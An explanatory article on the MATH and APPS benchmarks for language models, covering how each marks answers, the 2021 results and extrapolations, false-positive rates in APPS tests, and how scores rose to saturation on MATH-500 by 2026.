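# The MATH and APPS benchmarks of Hendrycks, Song, Steinhardt and colleagues

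## What are MATH and APPS, and how do they mark an answer?

MATH and APPS are benchmarks for language models, the AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking, which researchers use to compare models. MATH came out in March 2021 and has 12,500 problems from American school mathematics competitions. APPS followed in May 2021 with 10,000 programming problems from coding websites. Both come mainly from the University of California, Berkeley, and Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt worked on both. Each benchmark uses a computer program to mark every answer, so what a score means depends a good deal on which answers the program accepts.

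### Who made them, and why

Hendrycks was a doctoral student at Berkeley when the two datasets appeared. The title page of Hendrycks's dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), lists Steinhardt as chair of the committee and Song as co-chair. According to a footnote in the APPS paper, Hendrycks and Steven Basart contributed equally, and according to a questionnaire at the back, the student authors collected the data. Song co-authored both papers, but neither describes what she contributed.

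Hendrycks, Song and Steinhardt had already worked together on a broader test, now called MMLU. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with four possible answers to each question. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, got 43.9%, where guessing would get 25%, and nine of its ten worst subjects were heavy on mathematics or calculation. But MMLU had only a few hundred mathematics questions, and a model only had to choose an answer, whereas on MATH and APPS it has to produce one itself.

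Benchmarks were also saturating quickly, meaning that the best models scored so close to the maximum that the tests no longer separated them. Top models beat the human score on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, in about a year, and did the same on its harder replacement, SuperGLUE, in about as long. Hendrycks and the others wanted tests that left more room for improvement, partly as an early warning. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, intended theirs to help others "to better forecast reasoning capabilities". Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, point out that automatic programming could one day produce malicious code or replace jobs, and argue that someone should track it.

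Most mathematics tests for AI before 2021 asked for either formal proofs or routine calculation. Formal proofs are written in a language that a proof-checking program can verify. Translating ordinary mathematics into such a language takes a great deal of time, so these tests covered little of mathematics as people write it. A typical calculation problem, from the DeepMind Mathematics dataset, is to divide 1136975704 by −142121963. Large models could do most of that dataset by 2020. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test the ability to look at an unfamiliar problem, pick out a promising trick and chain several such steps together, which neither kind of test measured.

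Several earlier code datasets marked a model's program by comparing its text with a human-written one, often using BLEU, a score for how many short runs of words two texts share. This is a poor way to judge a program, since two correct programs can look nothing alike and one wrong character can break a program that otherwise matches. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried BLEU on APPS, a small version of the model GPT-2 scored higher than GPT-Neo on the harder problems, although GPT-Neo passed more of the tests. APPS runs the programs instead, as an earlier dataset called SPoC did. But SPoC gave the model line-by-line pseudocode to translate, while APPS describes each problem in ordinary English, in 293 words on average, and the model has to work out the method.

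### MATH: a boxed answer and a string comparison

MATH stands for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics. Its 12,500 problems come from the AMC 10 and AMC 12 (national contests for secondary-school students), the AIME (the harder round that follows them) and other competitions. The training set has 7,500 problems and the test set has 5,000. Researchers can use the training problems to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on examples of the task. They can instead show the model a few solved examples in its prompt, which is called few-shot testing. Many later scores are for MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the test set.

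Each MATH problem belongs to one of seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra, and precalculus. Problems also have a difficulty level from 1 to 5, a scale taken from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. The levels are relative to the subject, so a level 5 problem in prealgebra may be easier than a level 5 problem in precalculus. Roughly, the first questions on the AMC 8, a contest for younger students, are level 1, and AIME questions are level 5. Diagrams are written as drawing code, so a text-only model can attempt geometry problems. Every problem has a full worked solution that models can train on.

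In one problem from the paper, Tom has one red marble, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones. How many different pairs can he choose? The worked solution has two cases. Tom can choose two yellow marbles, which gives one pair, or marbles of two different colours, which gives $\binom{4}{2}=6$ pairs because there are four colours. The answer is 7. Forgetting the yellow pair gives 6, and treating the yellow marbles as distinct gives 15.

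A model receives the question and generates text, which may include written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The final answer goes inside a "boxed" command, which draws a frame around it in LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics. The marking program extracts the contents of the box and normalises them, which means it ignores spaces, accepts an answer with or without its unit, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number, and allows the factors of a polynomial in any order. The stored answers also follow set rules, such as giving probabilities as simplified fractions. The program marks the answer right only if the two strings are then identical, a test called exact match. In the problem about Tom's marbles, the model's "7" matches the stored "7", so the model earns one of the 5,000 available marks.

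Final answers in MATH are short, so it is easy to see when two attempts agree. This allows researchers to use majority voting, which means sampling many solutions to a problem and submitting the most common final answer.

Exact match does not assess the reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example in which the task is to find the smallest value of $(a^2+b^2)/(a-b)$, given that $a>b>0$ and $ab=8$. GPT-2 wrote a series of false inequalities that happened to end in the correct answer, a boxed 8, so it would get full marks under exact match.

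The rules can also mark a correct answer wrong. Another problem in the paper has the answer $\frac{1-\sqrt{2}}{2}$, which a model could also write as $\frac{1}{2}-\frac{\sqrt{2}}{2}$, and none of the published rules obviously covers that. Hendrycks and colleagues thought their rules would catch nearly all such cases, but other people have since written other marking programs for the same problems, with mixed results. The clearest measurement is in *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face had been ranking models on 1,324 of the level 5 problems. Its marker was written to find the answer in a set closing sentence, and it failed on many answers that came in a box, the format the original marker used. When the company re-marked all 3,751 models with a better program, scores rose by 4.66 percentage points on average,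 and those of the DeepSeek models almost tripled. A difference of a few points between two published MATH scores may therefore come from the marking alone, unless both used the same program.

### Six students and twenty problems

To get a rough idea of how people do on MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues gave six university computer science students 20 problems chosen at random from the test set. The students had one hour and no calculator.

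| Participant | Score out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Does not like mathematics | 8 |
| Ambivalent toward mathematics | 13 |
| Likes mathematics | 14 |
| Likes mathematics | 15 |
| Perfect AMC 10 score, several times at the US national olympiad | 18 |
| Three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 18 |

The often-repeated figures of 40% for an ordinary student and 90% for a gold medallist are the first and last rows of this table, so each comes from one person. Each person answered only 20 questions, so one question is worth five percentage points. By a standard formula for proportions, 8 right out of 20 is compatible with a score of about 22% to 61% on the full test set, and 18 out of 20 with about 70% to 97%. All six people had the same questions, so an easy or hard selection would have shifted every score. The selection included both easy and hard questions. One was to find the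 number other than 15 whose square is 225, and another was to find the minimum of a sum of two square roots, one of which contains a further square root.

Four of the six people tested were authors on the paper and the other two were their friends or acquaintances, so the group wasn't a sample of any wider population either. Allowing three minutes a question and no calculator also partly tested speed and careful arithmetic. The gold medallist's two misses were both arithmetic slips, and Hendrycks and colleagues put expert performance at 100% in principle, given enough time. The exercise does show that MATH is hard for some capable students and that competition training probably helps a lot. An average human score can't be worked out from it, and Hendrycks and colleagues offered it only as a rough comparison. APPS doesn't have even a rough human comparison.

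### APPS: running the program

APPS stands for Automated Programming Progress Standard. Its problems come from sites where programmers practise and compete, including Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces. The student authors spent six months cleaning up the problems, and removed duplicates and any that needed a picture. Half of the 10,000 problems are for training and half for testing. The benchmark also includes 232,421 solutions by human programmers and 131,777 test cases. A test case is an input and the output that a correct program must give for it.

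APPS problems have three levels of difficulty. Introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string, suit someone with a year or two of programming experience. Interview problems are like the questions in technical job interviews, and competition problems are at the level of the hardest school and university contests. The test set has 1,000 introductory, 3,000 interview and 1,000 competition problems, so interview problems make up most of an overall APPS score.

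Problems also come in two formats. In the call-based format, the model usually gets the first line of a function and has to complete the function so that it returns the answer. In the standard input format, it gets no starting code and has to write a whole program that reads the input and prints the answer.

All of this material was on public websites, so a model's training data may include some of the test problems or their answers, which is called contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues filtered likely overlaps out of the code they used to train GPT-2, but GPT-Neo's training data, which other people had built, had no such filter.

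Inspect Evals' *APPS*, the benchmark's page in a UK government library of AI tests, includes a sample problem. In it, a year is lucky if at most one of its digits is not zero, so 100 and 40000 are lucky and 12 is not. Given the current year, a program must print the number of years until the next lucky one. In the page's three test cases, 4 should give 1, 201 should give 99, and 4000 should give 1000.

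Suppose a model writes a program that looks only at the size of the leading digit, and so prints 1 for a one-digit year, 100 for a three-digit year and 1000 for a four-digit year. It is right for 4 and for 4000. For 201 it prints 100 instead of 99. The program is wrong, yet it passes two test cases out of three, and APPS has two metrics that treat such a program differently. Let $P$ be the number of problems and $C_p$ the number of test cases for problem $p$, and let $n_p$ be how many of those test cases the model's program passes. Then

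$$\text{test case average}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{n_p}{C_p}$$

$$\text{strict accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of problems with } n_p=C_p}{P}$$

The test case average is the share of test cases that the model's program passes on each problem, averaged over all problems. Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the program passes every test case.

Now add a second problem with ten test cases, and say the model's program passes all ten. The test case average is $(2/3+1)/2$, or about 83%. Strict accuracy is $(0+1)/2$, or 50%. (Pooling all thirteen test cases would give 12/13, or 92%, but APPS averages within each problem first, so a problem with many test cases counts no more than a problem with few.)

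Hendrycks and colleagues included the more lenient metric because the models of 2021 fully solved so few problems that strict accuracy might have hidden real improvement. They expected later researchers to need only strict accuracy, and Inspect Evals does give credit only when a program passes every test. Strict accuracy is also the better measure of whether a model can program, since a program that is right on two inputs out of three is of little use.

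### How far to trust a pass

Even strict accuracy depends on the quality of the test cases. The three on the Inspect Evals page are the same three examples given in the question, so a program that only stored those answers would pass them all. A wrong program that passes the test cases is a false positive, and published estimates of how common these are in APPS look inconsistent. Hendrycks and colleagues put the rate below 1%, while Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) put it at 60% in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, a paper from Google's DeepMind about a system for programming contests.

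The APPS test set has 21.2 test cases per problem on average, but some problems have only two, and a wrong program can easily pass both by luck if the output is always YES or NO. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore read every GPT-Neo program that had passed a problem with two or three test cases. Of the 12 programs that passed two-test problems, 8 were wrong, as was 1 of the 6 that passed three-test problems. They calculated the rate of false passes on two-test problems as 8/(890−4), or 0.9%. The 890 is evidently the number of two-test problems, and the 4 are the ones GPT-Neo really solved, which leaves 886 problems with a wrong program.

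Li and colleagues took 50 APPS problems that their model had passed, read one accepted program for each, and reported the share of those 50 programs that were wrong.

| | Two-test problems, Hendrycks and colleagues | Three-test problems, Hendrycks and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted programs read | 12 | 6 | 50 |
| Wrong among them | 8 | 1 | 30 |
| Published rate | 8/886 = 0.9% | 1/760 = 0.1% | 30/50 = 60% |
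| Wrong as a share of accepted | 67% | 17% | 60% |

The estimates hardly conflict, because the figure below 1% is the chance that a wrong program is accepted, while the 60% is the chance that an accepted program is wrong. The second matters more to anyone reading an APPS score, since the score counts accepted programs. On that measure, the APPS paper's own two-test sample gives 67%, slightly worse than DeepMind's figure. The paper's conclusion that the potential for noise was small seems too optimistic, at least for models as weak as GPT-Neo. There were only 4 real successes among 890 problems, so the wrong programs that were accepted outnumbered them, even though they were a tiny share of all wrong programs.

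By the same arithmetic, false passes make up a smaller share of a strong model's passes. If a model correctly solved 800 of the 890 problems, and the tests let through 0.9% of its 90 wrong programs, there would be about one false pass among 801. This estimate may be too low, since a strong model's mistakes are probably subtler and harder for two test cases to catch.

The samples are also small. With 50 programs, the true rate behind the 60% could easily be anywhere from 46% to 72%, and with 12 programs, the true rate behind the 67% could be anywhere from 39% to 86%. Hendrycks and colleagues read only programs for the problems with the fewest tests, although these 890 and 765 problems together make up a third of the test set. Li and colleagues used a validation split, problems set aside for checking a model during development, so their figure may not hold exactly for the test set.

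They also gave their model 10,000 attempts at each problem, while GPT-Neo had one. The usual metric for repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled programs passes all tests, and it can rise through luck as well as skill. Suppose that on some problem one sampled program in 10,000 is wrong but passes the tests. A single attempt then has a 0.01% chance of a false pass, but the chance of at least one in 10,000 independent attempts is $1-(1-0.0001)^{10000}$, or about 63%. Real samples from one model resemble each other, so the true chance would be different, but Li and colleagues also note that drawing fewer samples tends to lower the false positive rate. An APPS score based on one attempt per problem is therefore less prone to false passes than one based on thousands.

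Some accepted programs were correct but too slow for contest time limits, and counting those as failures raises DeepMind's figure from 60% to 70%. To reduce the number of wrong programs accepted in their own dataset, CodeContests, Li and colleagues added more tests. They altered existing inputs at random, kept a new input only if 30 known correct solutions all gave the same output for it, and dropped the problems that still had too few tests. The average number of tests per problem rose from about 12 to about 204, and the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell from 62% to 4%.

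## What did the first tests in 2021 find, and what did the authors conclude?

None of the first models tested scored above 6.9% on MATH, and the best one on APPS fully solved 56 of the 5,000 test problems. The authors concluded that solving MATH would need new algorithms. They were more hopeful about APPS, although the scores there were lower.

### Larger models barely helped on MATH

Hendrycks and colleagues tested two families of OpenAI models on MATH. They fine-tuned GPT-2 in four sizes, from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They tested the much larger GPT-3 few-shot, meaning that its prompt contained eight problems with their answers. Its answer to the next problem could be at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

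| Model | Parameters | Method | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | Fine-tuned | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | Fine-tuned | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | Fine-tuned | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | Fine-tuned | 6.9% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Few-shot | 5.2% |

A smaller version of GPT-3 scored lowest, at about 3%. Making GPT-2 fifteen times larger added only 1.5 percentage points to its score, and the full GPT-3 did worse than the smallest GPT-2. That last comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because GPT-2 had trained on 7,500 MATH problems and GPT-3 had seen only eight.

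The largest GPT-2 model solved about 15% of level 1 problems and about 4% of level 5 problems. It typically assigned its answers a probability close to 100% whether they were right or wrong, so these probabilities were little use for spotting its mistakes. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

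These results stood out because larger models were doing well on most other text tasks. For example, on the hardest questions of the C-Test, which involves continuing a sequence of letters, GPT-3 scored about 40% after the researchers converted the letters to numbers, compared with about 20% for average people.

### AMPS, a corpus of easier exercises

All the GPT-2 models in the table had also trained on easier mathematics. Mathematics is a small part of the text on the internet, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought that models might need the basics before they could learn from competition problems. They built AMPS (Auxiliary Mathematics Problems and Solutions), a 23-gigabyte training corpus. It has over 100,000 exercises with worked solutions from Khan Academy, a teaching website, ranging from addition to multivariable calculus. About 5 million more exercises come from 100 scripts written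 for Mathematica, a program for symbolic mathematics. One script generates problems about finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.

Without AMPS, the largest GPT-2 scored 5.5% instead of 6.9%, so training on the corpus helped about as much as a fifteenfold increase in size. The smallest GPT-2, with AMPS, did about as well as a GPT-3 model 130 times larger, with 13 billion parameters, that the researchers had fine-tuned on MATH without AMPS. The paper gives the GPT-3 model's score as 5.2% in the text and 5.6% in the main table.

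Adding three gigabytes of questions and answers from a mathematics forum did not help further. The 0.3-billion-parameter model's score fell from 6.2% to 6.0%, a difference of about ten problems that could easily be chance.

### Written steps made the answers worse

Since every MATH problem has a worked solution, the researchers could also test whether writing out the steps helps. Half of the fine-tuning examples gave only the final answer, and the other half gave the full solution. The same model could then answer either way, depending on the prompt.

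The largest GPT-2 scored 6.9% when it answered immediately and 5.3% when it wrote a solution first. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that early mistakes led to further ones, because the model continues from the text it has already written. Some of the solutions were good. GPT-2 correctly counted the three-digit numbers of the form "ab5" that are divisible by 3, using a shorter argument than the reference solution. But it gave the chance that a random walk goes all the way round a square in four steps as 5/10, or 1/2, when the right answer is 1/128.

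Training on solutions seemed to help GPT-2 a little even when it gave only a final answer. It scored 6.9% after training on both solutions and final answers, and 6.3% after training on final answers alone. That gap is about 30 problems out of 5,000, which could be chance. The drop from 6.9% to 5.3% when the model wrote a solution before answering is about 80 problems, which is less likely to be chance.

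In another experiment, the researchers gave the 0.7-billion-parameter GPT-2 part of the reference solution as a hint. Even when the hint included everything except the final answer, the model solved only about 40% of the problems. In the problem about Tom's marbles, such a hint would stop at "1 + 6 =", and the model would only have to write 7. Some solutions end with a harder step, so some of the failures are more understandable.

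Later work found that written steps can help a great deal. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) greatly improved models' performance on tasks such as long addition by training them to write down intermediate results. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) found that prompting for steps helped only once models reached around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps that lowered their scores. GPT-2 was far below that size. GPT-3 was above it, but its prompt on MATH left out the worked solutions to save space, and 20 tokens gave it almost no room to write its own steps. The 2021 result was probably right for GPT-2, but GPT-3, the model most likely to benefit from written steps, had almost no chance to use them.

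### Where the figure of $10^{35}$ parameters comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40% on MATH, the score of the student who disliked mathematics. They assumed a log-linear trend, in which accuracy rises by the same number of points each time the model becomes ten times larger. They don't show the calculation, but the reconstruction below, which uses the results of the smallest and largest GPT-2 models in their table, gives the same figure.

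Going from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters is 1.18 tenfold increases, because $\log_{10} 15 \approx 1.18$. The gain per tenfold increase is therefore

$$\frac{6.9-5.4}{1.18}\approx 1.28 \text{ percentage points}$$

Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, and so

$$\frac{33.1}{1.28}\approx 26 \text{ tenfold increases}$$

Starting from 1.5 billion parameters, this gives $1.5\times10^{9}\times10^{26}$, or about $10^{35}$. GPT-3 had $1.75\times10^{11}$.

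The exact number means very little because it rests on four small models whose scores differ by 1.5 points in total. By a standard formula for the difference between two proportions, the true gap between the smallest and the largest could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.4 points, which would put the estimate anywhere from $10^{25}$ to $10^{79}$ parameters. The estimate also depends on extending a straight line. If accuracy were instead multiplied by 1.28 for every fifteenfold increase in size, as it was for GPT-2, reaching 40% would take about $4\times10^{17}$ parameters. That is still about two million times the size of GPT-3, so all of these estimates support the broader point that making the same kind of model bigger was not a practical way to solve MATH.

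However, they all assume that only the model's size changes, while the training method and data stay the same and the model still answers immediately. AMPS had already shown that better data could replace a fifteenfold increase in size, so there was reason to expect this assumption to fail.

A later result gives a rough check on the straight-line trend from GPT-2, which would put a model with 540 billion parameters at about 10% on MATH. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports 8.8% for PaLM, a Google model of that size. Minerva, a version of PaLM with further training on mathematics, scored 33.6% at the same size.

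### A conditional claim that readers took as a forecast

In the MATH paper, Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that if the trends continued, simply using bigger versions of existing models would not solve MATH in the foreseeable future, and strong results would need "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs". They did not say how long such breakthroughs would take, so a reader who thought better methods were close could accept the argument and still expect fast progress.

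Even so, readers could easily take the paper as a prediction of slow progress. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 240*, Clark (2021) called MATH "unbeatable" in the headline and wrote that "we're a long, long way from solving it". According to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In*, at least one person told the group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do, and Steinhardt was somewhat worried about this too.

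### APPS: a few easy programs

For APPS, Hendrycks and colleagues trained two sizes of GPT-2 on 30 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and then fine-tuned them on the APPS training problems. They also fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an openly available model similar in design to GPT-3, whose original training data included code from GitHub. They gave GPT-3 only a prompt with two solved examples. The counts in this table were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

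| Model | Introductory problems solved (of 1,000) | Interview (of 3,000) | Competition (of 1,000) | Strict accuracy | Test case average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.1 billion | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.40% | 6.16% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 13 | 21 | 0 | 0.68% | 7.96% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 39 | 17 | 0 | 1.12% | 10.15% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, few-shot | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.06% | 0.55% |

GPT-Neo's lead came entirely from the introductory problems, where its strict accuracy was 3.9% and it passed almost 15% of the test cases. It solved slightly fewer interview problems than the larger GPT-2 model. Its 56 successes probably include the nine false positives that the researchers found by hand. If so, GPT-Neo solved at most 47 problems, or 0.94%.

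GPT-3 solved three problems out of 5,000. Two were simple tasks such as writing a given algebraic expression as code. The third was about a game in which two players, Mahmoud and Ehab, take turns subtracting from a number. Mahmoud moves first and may subtract only even numbers, Ehab may subtract only odd ones, and a player who can't move loses. The rule for who wins takes some thought to find but is simple. Mahmoud wins if the starting number is even, and Ehab wins if it is odd. GPT-3's program checked this. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 might have memorised the solution or made a lucky guess from the wording.

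About 59% of GPT-3's programs for introductory problems could not run because of a syntax error, such as a missing colon or bad indentation, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's. Even the smallest GPT-2 made fewer syntax errors than GPT-3, so training on code evidently mattered more than model size for avoiding them. The authors thought that separate tools for repairing syntax might soon be unnecessary.

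Performance improved more from the larger GPT-2 to GPT-Neo than between the two sizes of GPT-2, although the increase in size was much smaller. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that progress was speeding up with size or that GPT-Neo had a better design. Contamination could also explain the improvement, since GPT-Neo's training data was unfiltered. The authors argued against memorisation because models did worse on harder problems, whereas they expected memorised answers to be equally common at every level. This argument isn't conclusive, since the short programs that solve easy problems are probably also easier to memorise.

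### How BLEU ranked the models wrongly

The researchers used BLEU, which measures text overlap, to compare each generated program with every human solution to the same problem, and kept the highest score.

| Problem level | BLEU, GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | BLEU, GPT-Neo | Test case average, GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Test case average, GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 26.8 | 27.1 | 5.64% | 14.68% |
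| Interview | 29.7 | 29.1 | 6.93% | 9.85% |
| Competition | 30.2 | 29.3 | 4.37% | 6.54% |

GPT-Neo had a higher BLEU score than GPT-2 only on introductory problems, and only by 0.3 points, although it passed more than twice as many test cases there and solved almost four times as many problems. Averaged over the whole test set, BLEU comes to about 29.2 for GPT-2 and 28.7 for GPT-Neo, so a researcher using only BLEU would have picked the worse model. BLEU was also highest on competition problems, although neither model solved any of those.

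### Why the authors were more hopeful about APPS

In the APPS paper, Hendrycks and colleagues called code generation "challenging but tractable" and thought that models were beginning to learn to program, but added that solving APPS with a reasonable amount of computing power might require better algorithms or model designs. The two papers' conclusions therefore differ less than their tone suggests, although the MATH paper states much more firmly that new methods were necessary.

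The scores alone don't clearly support even that difference. Between the smallest and largest GPT-2, accuracy on MATH rose by 28% of its starting value and strict accuracy on APPS by 70%, which makes APPS look more tractable. But in percentage points, the gain was 1.5 on MATH and only 0.28 on APPS. By the straight-line method behind the $10^{35}$ figure, a model would need about $10^{174}$ parameters to reach 40% on APPS. The authors made no such extrapolation for APPS, and their optimism seems to have come mainly from GPT-Neo's results on introductory problems and the fall in syntax errors.

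## How did scores rise, and what do high scores show?

The best score on MATH rose from 6.9% in March 2021 to more than 96% by January 2026. The highest published scores on APPS are only around 70%, and developers mostly stopped reporting APPS scores before anyone had shown that the benchmark was saturated. The record of MATH scores is also much more complete, although the tests behind them used different problems, numbers of attempts and marking programs.

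| Model | Announced | Problems | How it produced its answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | June 2022 | Full test set | One solution | 33.6% |
| Minerva | June 2022 | Full test set | Most common answer of 64 | 50.3% |
| OpenAI research model | May 2023 | MATH-500 | Most common answer of 1,860 | 69.6% |
| OpenAI research model | May 2023 | MATH-500 | Solution rated best of 1,860 | 78.2% |
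| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | MATH, no subset named | One solution | 61% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | MATH, no subset named | Most common answer of 32 | 73.7% |
| o1 | September 2024 | 500 problems | One solution, after long reasoning | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 500 problems | One solution, after long reasoning | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 500 problems | One solution, after long reasoning | 96.4% |

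### Better data and many attempts

Google made Minerva by further training its PaLM model on 38.5 billion tokens of web pages and scientific papers. Formulas are often lost when web pages are converted to training text, so the Minerva team took care to keep them. The prompt included four problems with worked solutions, and the model could write up to 512 tokens, compared with 20 for GPT-3 in 2021.

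*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* gives results for three model sizes, which help separate the causes of the rise. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 4.4%. The further training raised this to 27.6%, and majority voting over 256 solutions raised it to 43.4%. A model about a third the size of GPT-3 therefore passed 40%, a score that would have required $10^{35}$ parameters on the 2021 trend.

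Voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually few ways to write the right answer. Suppose a model answers the problem about Tom's marbles with 7, the correct answer, in 40% of its attempts, 6 in 25%, 15 in 20%, and various other numbers in the rest. The most common answer among 64 independent attempts will be 7 about 90% of the time. If 6 were the model's most likely answer, the vote would be wrong more often than a single attempt would be.

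Google also marked answers more leniently than Hendrycks and colleagues had. It used algebra software to check whether two expressions were equal, so $1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}/3$ counted as the same answer. This may have raised Minerva's scores a little, but PaLM's low score suggests it wasn't a major cause of the rise.

### Grading each step, and the origin of MATH-500

A good judge model can choose among many solutions better than a vote can. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of judge at OpenAI. One learned from whether each solution's final answer was right, and the other from PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 human labels on individual steps. For each problem, a separate model wrote 1,860 solutions, and the judge picked the one it rated highest.

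Majority voting scored 69.6%, the judge trained on final answers 72.4%, and the judge trained on steps 78.2%. A judge trained on final answers learns to give high scores to solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, like GPT-2's false inequalities in 2021. Step labels also show where a solution first goes wrong.

These scores are for 500 problems. The researchers wanted more training material than the 7,500 official training problems, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set and kept a random 500 for testing. Other researchers adopted those 500 as MATH-500, which takes less compute to run than the full test set. However, a score of about 70% on 500 problems has a margin of error of about four points either way. A model trained on PRM800K may also have seen up to 90% of the original test set, so only MATH-500 can still test it fairly.

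Lightman and colleagues knew that MATH problems were also discussed online and might be in their other training data, so they also tested on questions from exams newer than that data. On 84 recent AMC questions, with 100 solutions per question, the step judge got 53.2% and majority voting got 32.8%. Judging steps was therefore still better on new problems. The lower scores don't show that the MATH results were inflated, since AMC questions are probably harder than the average MATH problem and the model had fewer attempts.

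By March 2024, a model could do nearly as well without thousands of attempts. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports 61% for Claude 3 Opus with one solution and four examples in the prompt, compared with 33.6% for Minerva. Claude 3 Opus scored 60.1% without any examples. Voting over 32 solutions added about 13 points.

### Models trained to reason at length

The next large rise came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems, gets a reward for success, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which had learned this way to write a long chain of thought before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such a model can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again within a single solution. GPT-2, by contrast, had done worse when it wrote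 out its steps.

Vals AI, a company that tests models, reports on its *MATH 500* leaderboard (2026) that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 76.8% when it answered normally and 91.6% in its "thinking" mode. Longer reasoning therefore raised its score by almost 15 points.

By 9 January 2026, the top three models on that leaderboard were Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4%, Grok 4 at 96.2% and GPT-5 at 96.0%. Each was one problem ahead of the next. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models because it is saturated.

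Another testing company, Artificial Analysis, reported even higher scores. Its *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists GPT-5 at 99.4% and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at 99.2%. Vals AI had o3 at 94.6%, and that 4.6-point difference is larger than the gap between first and eighteenth place on Vals AI's own leaderboard. The companies may have used different sets of 500 problems, and their prompts, settings and marking could also differ.

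Some of the remaining failures are real mistakes. In one that Vals AI displays, a model had to calculate $1/\cos^2 10° + 1/\sin^2 20° + 1/\sin^2 40°$. It correctly reduced the problem to 3 plus three numbers, which it gave as about 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031. These add up to 9, but the model wrote 8 and answered 11 instead of 12.

Wrong reference answers could also limit scores, since a model that solved such a problem correctly would be marked wrong. GPT-5 scored 99.4% on the 500 problems, so at most three of them can have wrong reference answers, unless GPT-5 gave the same wrong answers, which it might do if it had memorised them.

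Models took somewhat longer to do well on the hardest problems. The research group Epoch AI tested only the 1,324 level 5 problems because models weren't yet scoring near the maximum on them. But in early 2025, o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, solved 94.3% of a sample of 279 level 5 problems. The largest GPT-2 had solved about 4% of problems at that level.

### APPS scores stop at about 70%

Early progress on APPS came mostly from generating more programs per problem. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on code, solved 4.14% of introductory problems with one attempt each. With 1,000 attempts each, at least one program passed for 25% of the problems. This measure, pass@1000, relies on the hidden test cases to find the program that works. A more realistic method runs all 1,000 programs on the examples in the question and submits one that passes. This method kept most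 of the gain.

DeepMind's AlphaCode used the same idea with more samples. A one-billion-parameter version, fine-tuned on APPS, did much better than Codex on the harder levels when it could submit five of the 50,000 programs it generated. The overall figures in this table are averages weighted by each level's share of the test set.

| Model and attempts | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall |
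|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, one attempt | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% | 0.9% |
| Codex, any of 1,000 | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% | 7.9% |
| Codex, one chosen from 1,000 | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% | 6.7% |
| AlphaCode, five chosen from 50,000 | 20.36% | 9.66% | 7.75% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 with CodeChain | 71.1% | 55.0% | 23.3% | 51.9% |

The last row comes from a survey, *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025). CodeChain is a method in which the model revises its programs by reusing parts of earlier attempts. The survey gives its overall score as 61.5%, but averaging its scores on the three difficulty levels, weighted by each level's share of the test set, gives only 51.9%. The 61.5% therefore probably comes from a selection with a larger share of easy problems. REx, another method that has GPT-4 repair its own programs, reached about 70%.

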